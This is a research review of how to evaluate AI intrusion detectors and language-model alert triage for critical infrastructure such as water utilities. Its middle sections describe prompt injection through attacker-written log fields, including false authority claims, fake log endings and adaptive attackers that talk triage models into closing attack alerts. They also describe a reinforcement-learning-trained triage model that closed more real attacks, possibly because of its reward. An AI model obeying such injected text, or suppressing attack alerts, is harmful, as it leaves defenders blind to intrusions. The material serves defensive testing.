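Three of the models earned at least half the points without seeing any log entries. They more likely memorised answers than guessed them, because easily guessed questions would have helped all the models, and the others earned under 20%. Kassianik and colleagues do not claim that the test shows how the models got the answers.

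Opus 4.8, Terra and Sol are within three points of one another in the first column, but searching the logs added 53 points to Terra's score and only 14 to Sol's. The full test is therefore much better evidence of investigative skill for Terra than for Sol. A low score without logs does not rule out memorisation, because a model may decline to guess or may recall the case only when given the logs. The probes were also single runs, while the main scores average three. Scores varied a good deal between runs. When Kassianik and colleagues retested Sol after their account gained a higher access level, its main score was 78.8%.

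Wu and colleagues argue that leakage into ExCyTIn-Bench is unlikely because the benchmark is new. That argument weakens with every later model, since the code is public and Microsoft (2025) promoted the benchmark in October 2025. Microsoft also reports using feedback from the benchmark to find weaknesses in its own security models. This is a sensible way to improve the models, but it makes the benchmark unsuitable as their final test.

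The staged attacks in ExCyTIn-Bench imitate known ones, including a 2021 ransomware campaign, so a model that knows how the real campaign unfolded has a good idea of where to search. It still has to find the answer, which may be an account identifier from a fictional company. Chona and colleagues went further and changed the times and names in their public recordings so that memorised answers would no longer fit. Scores were near 4%, so memory can hardly have helped much. But testing a model on attacks from before its training ended doesn't measure how it would handle a technique invented afterwards, just as testing a detector on familiar malware families doesn't measure how it handles new ones.

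### What a triage model throws away

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, which also supplied the toolchain test of MalConv, follows attacks from the detectors to a language model and then to the analysts. Jérémy Canale wrote it alone, and the data for this part are simulated. The simulated company has 200 employees, produces about 415,000 log events a day and runs on systems modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own. Canale wrote 26 types of attack and some harmless activity that resembles them. In the main runs, about 35 attacks a day hit the company, far more than a real company of that size would see. Canale regards the good results as best cases because every system keeps complete logs and shared identifiers link them.

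The first experiments have no language model and show how much an alert budget matters.

| Detector | False alarms a day | Recall at that volume | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Rules with exceptions tuned to the company | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Combined signals from tuned rules, shared between linked accounts and machines | 19 | 71% | 71% |

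Even a budget of 100 false alarms a day leaves signatures with a recall of 1%. The detectors in the last two rows do better because they add up weak evidence. Each account or machine has a risk r, and a new signal of weight w changes it to

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w).

Two signals of weight 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, enough for an alert. A rule that fires often gets a small weight. When the company grew tenfold, one of the better combinations' recall at no more than ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%, because there was ten times as much harmless activity for each attack.

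Canale then sent the alerts to a language model, which could close them. The next table covers a simulated two-day period with 73 attacks, of which the detectors had found 39. An attack counts as lost when the model closes every alert about it.

| Triage | Recall | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 32.7 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model | 30% | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
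| Gemini 4, a stronger one | 37% | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks. Precision rose from 57% to 88%, so analysts would have seen a much cleaner list with no sign of the missing attacks. Android detectors showed the same pattern over time, as recall fell sharply while false alarms stayed rare.

Canale also trained a small open model, with four billion parameters, on labelled alerts. After one round of ordinary training, it wrongly closed 36% of the attack alerts of types it had not seen. He then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and 0 for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it on, so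 closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4. All six reinforcement-learning runs produced a model that closed more attacks of unseen types, between 43% and 86%. Canale suspects that this incentive caused the increase but could not confirm it. A second round of ordinary training lowered the figure to 13%.

### Text that the attacker writes

A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so text in the data can act as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Security logs are unusually exposed to it because attackers write part of them, such as the web addresses they request, the user names they try and the command lines of their programs. Attackers can do this without access to the defender's systems, since logs record the requests and login attempts they send.

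Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this in May 2026 on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old. For each experiment, they generated 200 artificial log entries and added text to the 120 malicious ones. The model then labelled or summarised each entry. The table gives the share of malicious entries for which the added text worked, first with no defence and then with the model's output restricted to a few fixed choices.

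| Added text | Labels, no defence | Labels, restricted | Summaries, no defence | Summaries, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| A false claim to speak for the security team | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% |
| An imitation of the end of the log, followed by a harmless verdict | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% |
| Instructions disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

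Summaries were the most vulnerable to manipulation. Manipulated summaries usually omitted the attack or played it down rather than explicitly calling it harmless, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed most successful manipulations.

Across all the experiments, which also covered recommended actions, the average success rate was 26.6% with no defence and 11.8% with restricted output, the best defence on average. Those averages include two kinds of text that almost never worked, which an attacker would avoid. For labelling, the best defence on average was not the best against the most effective text, false claims of authority, which succeeded 33% of the time with restricted output but 15% when the prompt marked each field as untrusted data.

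Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings. It predicted that a direct order to ignore instructions would succeed 92% of the time in labelling without a defence, but the real model never obeyed. Results on one model, including theirs on GPT-4o mini, may predict another model's behaviour just as poorly.

The added text in that study was fixed in advance. Canale tested an adaptive attacker, a language model that wrote text for fields it could legitimately control, saw only whether the triage model closed the alert, and tried again. Flash-Lite closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks before the attacker had added anything. It closed 22% of the remaining 27 after one attempt and 56% within eight, so about three-quarters of the 46 attacks got past it. Gemini 4 closed the alerts for four of 28 attacks before any text was added, and 17% of the others after one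 attempt. Later attempts brought no further successes, but the attacker had only four tries against this model.

The winning texts were plausible explanations rather than instructions, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair. Telling the model to treat every field as data does not defend against this, because the model can treat a false explanation as data and still be misled by it. An analyst who could not check the story might believe it too.

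In 2025, researchers tested twelve published defences against manipulated text by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much the number of attempts matters. One language model tried to manipulate another through text that the other had to process, in 21 scenarios such as sorting support tickets or auditing a supplier. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender across 945 contests.

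| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in the first round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In a single-round test, all three models would have looked almost immune, and attack success rates were still rising at the fifteenth round. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker with the same number of attempts but no memory of them never succeeded. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, these worked 67% of the time against the model they were designed for and 12% against the other two. A fixed collection of attacks on older models would therefore make a new model look safer than it is.

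The defender in the main test had no memory of earlier rounds. When it was given that memory, the same attacker's success rate in three scenarios fell from 57% to 31%. A triage system that judges each alert separately lacks that advantage. None of the defenders in these contests could use tools, and the scenarios did not involve reading security logs, so the percentages do not transfer to triage. The attacking models may also have refused to write some texts that a human attacker would try.

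### Fixed rules around the model

One remedy is to limit in advance what the model may decide. Canale first let the model close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the detectors had put the risk below 0.9. With this rule, Flash-Lite lost 11 attacks instead of 17, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. The adaptive attacker's success within eight attempts fell from 56% to 30%, and from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4. But stated confidence is a weak safeguard. The small model that Canale trained stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because all its training examples had done so.

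He then built a complete system with better detectors in front of the model. Rare and severe signals went straight to analysts, as did every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more, and the model received only the rest. Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks (61%), with 17.8 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to 5.8 a day without filtering out any detected attacks, but 102 of the 127 went to analysts regardless of its output.

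On data from three new periods, the system kept 57% of the attacks, and the model lost four of the 23 that depended on it. The adaptive attacker failed to hide any of seven attacks from the complete system, which is encouraging, but seven attacks are far too few to give a reliable rate.

The 61% also combines two very different results. Canale wrote 16 of the attack types before he tuned the rules and the other ten afterwards. The system caught 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the earlier types, but 14 of 81 (17%) of the later ones. The language model lost none of the attacks in these periods, so the whole gap arose in the detectors, and a better language model after them could not have closed it. Industrial detectors failed similarly when Kus and colleagues left whole attack types out of the training data. Because Canale wrote the attacks, the harmless activity and the rules, the 17% is probably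 the better guide to how the system would handle someone else's attacks.

Canale's few results on real logs are poor. He ran the detectors on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a red team's activity. The detectors had only one kind of log, so they could not check it against another, and the red team's logins looked like the millions of harmless first-time logins. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the detectors raised one correct alert.

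## How should an AI defender of a critical system be tested?

A few hours or days of checking would have exposed many of the errors in published tests. It therefore makes sense to run these quick checks first and stop if the detector fails one. Otherwise, testers may pay a team to attack a detector that has only learned to recognise its testbed.

| Step | Error it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
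| 1. Audit the raw data | Wrong labels, failed attacks, duplicated records | Days of an analyst's time |
| 2. Try identifiers alone and a trivial baseline | Shortcuts, and complexity that adds nothing | Hours |
| 3. Hold out whole sites, traffic generators and attack types | Dependence on one network, tool or kind of attack | A second set of recordings |
| 4. Keep time order and freeze the threshold | Temporal leakage, tuning on the test data | Months of waiting, or older training data |
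| 5. Report recall within an alert budget | Scores that ignore the base rate | Little, though the published figure usually falls |
| 6. Let a separate team attack | Weakness against an adaptive adversary | Weeks of skilled work |
| 7. Run in shadow mode and count the harm | Differences between laboratory and live system, costly wrong actions | Months of live running |
| 8. Repeat after every update | Decay and new faults | Part of the above, each time |

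### Checks on the data

The audit starts from the original packets or log lines. For each attack type, an analyst takes a random sample and checks that the attack reached its target and did what its label describes. This check would have caught the harmless version of DoS Hulk in CIC-IDS-2017. A vendor that kept only flow records cannot pass this step, and a buyer should count that against the product.

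The team then trains a simple model only on fields that reveal where an item came from, such as addresses, timestamps, time-to-live values or, for files, the compiler. If that model beats chance, the detector may be using the same leak. The equivalent test for a language model is to ask for the answer without providing the logs. GPT-5.5 earned more than half the points on a public investigation contest this way. The baseline can be a packet count, a range check or a list of known programs. Passing these checks proves little, because they cover only the identifiers that somebody thought to test.

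### Another site and another tool

A random split mostly tests how well a detector has memorised one recording. Beltiukov and colleagues staged password guessing against a web login page from their campus network, trained four kinds of model on the traffic, and tested them on traffic from machines at several cloud providers. After each round they looked for shortcuts the models relied on, then used their netUnicorn platform to record new traffic without those shortcuts. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four models.

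| Round | Change in how they collected the training data | Campus data | Cloud data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.0 | 0.56–0.66 |
| 2 | More varied machines | 0.97–1.0 | 0.61–0.78 |
| 3 | A new connection for each guess, more and more varied harmless traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

In the first round, all four models relied on the time-to-live value, because almost all the campus machines that produced harmless traffic had the same one. In the second, they relied on the window size in the server's first reply. The third-round rules used packet sizes, which could plausibly separate repetitive guessing from browsing. The campus scores fell while the cloud scores rose, so a team with only campus data would have kept the worst version. The researchers also doubled the first-round traffic without changing how they collected it, but this did not help, and the cloud scores were between 0.51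 and 0.57.

They also swapped the password-guessing program while staying on campus. The average F1 score was 0.84, because the models missed more of the hostile flows. Training on both programs raised it to 0.93, but that score no longer measures performance on an unseen tool.

These results cover one kind of attack, staged by one team on both networks, and the third round changed two things at once. They do show that the coding effort can be modest. Each change took 6 to 20 lines of code, and a whole experiment took 17 to 35 lines in netUnicorn, compared with 61 to 237 on three general-purpose systems. Much of that advantage disappears if one also counts the code for netUnicorn's reusable components.

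Holding out attack types requires no new recordings, only labels that identify the type of each attack. It can be the hardest of the three tests, as it was for the industrial detectors that fell from above 99% to below 15% on some types.

### Later data, a fixed threshold and an alert budget

The next test uses data recorded after the training data, and the detector is trained only on labels that existed on the day training ended. Before anyone opens the test data, the team writes down the model version, the threshold and the measure it will report. The team should also repeat the test from several start dates, because results from a single date can overstate how well a detector works. The test also has to include the delay before reliable labels arrive.

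The team then reports the recall at the frozen threshold and the number of false alarms a day, next to the number the staff on duty have agreed to handle. It should count attacks, not records, since 200 alerts about one scan are one detection. It should also list recall for each attack type, so that good results on noisy attacks do not hide a complete failure on quiet ones.

### A separate team of attackers

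People who did not build the detector should attack it, and at least one of their attacks must be designed for this detector. They and the builders should agree beforehand on the threat model, including the query budget. The report should then give recall after one, ten and 100 tries.

The defender should be attacked in two rounds. In the first, the attackers have a private copy of it and can fail as often as they like, which shows what could happen if somebody bought or stole the product. In the second, they see only what an outsider would see and every alarm counts against them, which shows whether staff would notice the attempts. If a vendor refuses to hand over a copy, the test report should state that nobody ran the first round. If the defender is a language model, the attackers should write text only into fields that a real intruder could control, and should remember their earlier attempts.

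### Shadow mode and the cost of wrong actions

In shadow mode, a detector receives live data and records what it would have done, but it cannot act and nobody relies on it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises operators to test first on equipment set aside for testing, then on realistic systems that are not in production, including real hardware, and only then in the plant. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way in, and a shadow installation can work this way.

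Shadow running gives good evidence about false alarms but almost none about recall, because real attacks are rare. Testers can get some evidence about recall without disturbing the plant by altering a copy of the live readings and feeding it to the detector.

If the defender can act, the team also has to put a price on its mistakes:

expected harm per year = the sum, over all types of action, of (wrong actions per year × cost of each).

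Suppose an agent would have wrongly disconnected an office computer 50 times a year, at $200 each time, and a pump controller once, at $100,000. The office mistakes would have cost $10,000 in total, a tenth as much as the controller mistake, but they would make up 98% of the error count.

The defender needs testing again after any change to the threshold, the training data, the plant or the language model behind an agent. The simpler checks can run automatically each time, while a full attack by a separate team may be practical only once a year or after a major change. The operator also has to know when something has changed. CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose their AI features, and to keep the ability to switch those features off.

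### What a test without misses proves

Suppose a detector misses a share p of attacks, and a team tests it on n independent attacks drawn from the same population. The chance that it misses none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

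| Attacks tested, none missed | Largest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The second row covers the complete triage system that Canale built. An adaptive attacker failed to hide any of seven attacks from it, but an attacker with a true success rate of one in three would still fail all seven times in about one test out of 17. Similarly, if an analyst auditing labels checks 60 random flows and finds no errors, up to 5% of the labels could still be wrong.

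Even these bounds are optimistic, because the attacks in a test are seldom independent. Thirty variants from one tool may amount to one or two independent trials. The 1,247 alerts in ALERT-BENCH came from a single campaign.

The bound assumes that attacks are drawn at random, but an adaptive attacker looks for one that works and then repeats it. If a detector misses 1% of possible variants, random testing will measure a miss rate near 1%, while an attacker who has found one of those variants may succeed every time. A clean result from an attack team shows only that this team, with the access and number of tries it had, found no way through. No formula turns that result into a probability that a more capable team would get through.

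### A worked example for a water utility

Recent attacks have given water utilities reason to want a detector. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes attacks on US utilities that investigators suspected Iran-linked groups had carried out. By October, according to an industry coalition, hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states had been affected (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*).

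A vendor offers a detector to a hypothetical utility with one treatment plant. The detector reads the plant's sensors once a minute, and the vendor claims 99% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, measured on SWaT, the replica treatment plant in Singapore. A week has 10,080 minutes, so that rate means about ten false alarms a week, but the control room can handle only two. The utility would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, and the vendor's recall figure does not apply at that rate.

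The utility therefore asks the vendor to support a narrower claim about the utility's own plant. The claim is that the detector catches at least 90% of attacks that send harmful commands or falsify one controller's readings, and warns operators of them within ten minutes. It also raises at most two false alarms a week and never operates equipment itself.

| Part of the claim | Evidence needed | Smallest useful amount |
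|---|---|---|
| It works on this plant | Recorded normal operation, checked against the maintenance log | One year, to cover every season |
| 90% of attacks | Attacks on a replica or simulation, designed by people who did not build the detector | 29 different attacks with no misses, or 46 with one |
| Falsified readings | A separate team with a copy of the detector, free to alter one controller's readings | An agreed number of tries per attack, stated in the report |
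| Two false alarms a week | Shadow running with a frozen threshold | 12 weeks with no more than 15 false alarms |
| It adds something | A simple range check on the same data | The same tests |

The budget allows 24 false alarms in 12 weeks, but the limit is set at 15 because a bad detector could look good by chance over so short a period. With 15 false alarms, the 95% upper bound is 23 in 12 weeks, which is just inside the budget, and with 16 it is just outside. This assumes that false alarms arrive independently. They may cluster on days of maintenance or heavy rain, in which case the utility needs a longer test. The utility must also fix the number of attacks in advance, because adding attacks until the result passes would invalidate the calculation.

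SWaT's operators staged 36 attacks in four days, so 29 attacks might take about a week once a replica exists. Building the replica would probably cost far more than running the attacks. Testing the detector on an altered copy of the live readings is cheaper, but it would not reveal how the plant would respond to a harmful command.

Suppose the vendor later offers to let the detector close valves by itself. At two false alarms a week, it would wrongly close valves about 100 times a year. Even twelve weeks in shadow mode without a wrong closure would still be compatible with a rate of one every four weeks, by the same 3/n rule. On this evidence, the utility should keep a person in charge of the valves.

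An operator may also find that it should spend the money elsewhere. Greig reports that much of the equipment in the 2026 attacks should never have been connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office systems. Fixing those faults costs less than testing a detector. CISA and its partners tell operators to consider whether an established technology meets the need before they turn to AI.

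### Exercises, ranges and competitions

Utilities that cannot attack their own plants can use a cyber range, a closed copy of a network on which people practise attack and defence. Published results come from few attacks. The live trial on the WADI water replica, for example, used five. DARPA's engagements were live exercises too, but later researchers have worked only from the recordings.

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, AI systems competed at a different skill, finding and repairing flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. Because the flaws were planted, the organisers knew the answers and nobody could have memorised them. A repair earned credit only if the program still worked, which is a practical way to count harm. The systems also found real flaws, so the skill was not limited to artificial examples. But no attacker was responding to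 them, so the contest is not evidence about detecting an intruder who adapts.

A Danish university project, described in Robust NIDS's *Datasets*, invites students to audit the standard intrusion datasets and to work with the telecoms company TDC NET to check new ones against real conditions.

### What official bodies require

Nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, issued the joint guidance on 3 December 2025. Besides testing in stages, they recommend comparing false positives with the base rate of true ones, running regular red-team attacks, and setting thresholds at which a plant goes back to systems without AI. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. The guidance is advisory, and its part on testing sets no minimum recall, number of trials or query budget.

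Guidance on AI agents is similar. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) for operators of critical infrastructure, among others. CIO Dive reports that the guidance recommends regular evaluation with red teams, and human approval where errors could have serious consequences, such as system resets. The Directorate repeated the call for regular adversarial testing of agents in July 2026.

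NIST, the US standards agency, is still drafting guidance. In April 2026, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a set of recommended practices for operators of critical infrastructure. The practices would cover agents that respond to cyber incidents, among other systems, and the announcement stressed resistance to attack and rigorous testing. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities, which would help attack teams state their limits in the same terms.

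The EU's AI Act is binding, but it may not apply to the detectors discussed here. The Act treats AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to withstand attempts to deceive them or poison their training data. However, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity from this category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI that monitors an electricity grid's network traffic for intruders as not high-risk, and AI used as a pressure sensor in a water system as high-risk.

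A detector that reads tank levels and pressures to find attacks could fall on either side, especially if operators also use it to notice dangerous conditions. Where the rules apply, they start on 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management.

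None of these documents requires a utility to test a detector against attackers who adapt to it. The closest legal duty is in European finance, where the Digital Operational Resilience Act makes selected firms undergo imitation attacks on their live systems, normally every three years. Those tests examine a firm's defences as a whole and do not measure any one detector's recall. In the United States, the coalition that Greig describes wants CISA to set mandatory basic security standards for operational technology, but only for equipment that federal agencies own.

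### Cost, secrecy and the common yardstick

The procedure is expensive for a small operator. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 water systems had contacted a new help centre by November 2026, after it opened in August. Utilities that need outside help with basic security are unlikely to employ attack teams. Those that buy the same product could share much of the cost by relying on one data audit and one attack by a separate team. Each plant still has to set its own threshold and run its own shadow test, because settings tuned on one industrial dataset did no better than random ones on another.

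Secrecy is harder to overcome. Publishing a list of successful evasions helps attackers, and companies guard data about their own security. Le cites an early study of the field whose main result was that it failed to collect such data. Operators can let outsiders test on site and publish only the threat model, the number of distinct attacks and the results for each type of attack. Readers would then have to trust the testers, which is a real loss, but they already have to trust vendors who publish much less.

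Without fixed benchmarks, detectors tested on different private networks are hard to compare. Even existing benchmarks allow less comparison than they seem to, because teams split, label and score the same recordings differently. One remedy is for a neutral body to hold the test data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST announced a platform of this type for AI models in July 2026, with exclusive data for selected areas. Hidden data would stop models from memorising answers, but the data would still age and would not include an attacker who responds. Developers who can submit many times would also gradually learn what scores well. Old public benchmarks can remain as a simple first test that rejects any detector that cannot beat a range check on SWaT. For later tests, researchers can standardise the rules, such as the alert budget, the attackers' access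 and the number of tries, even when each operator's data stay private.
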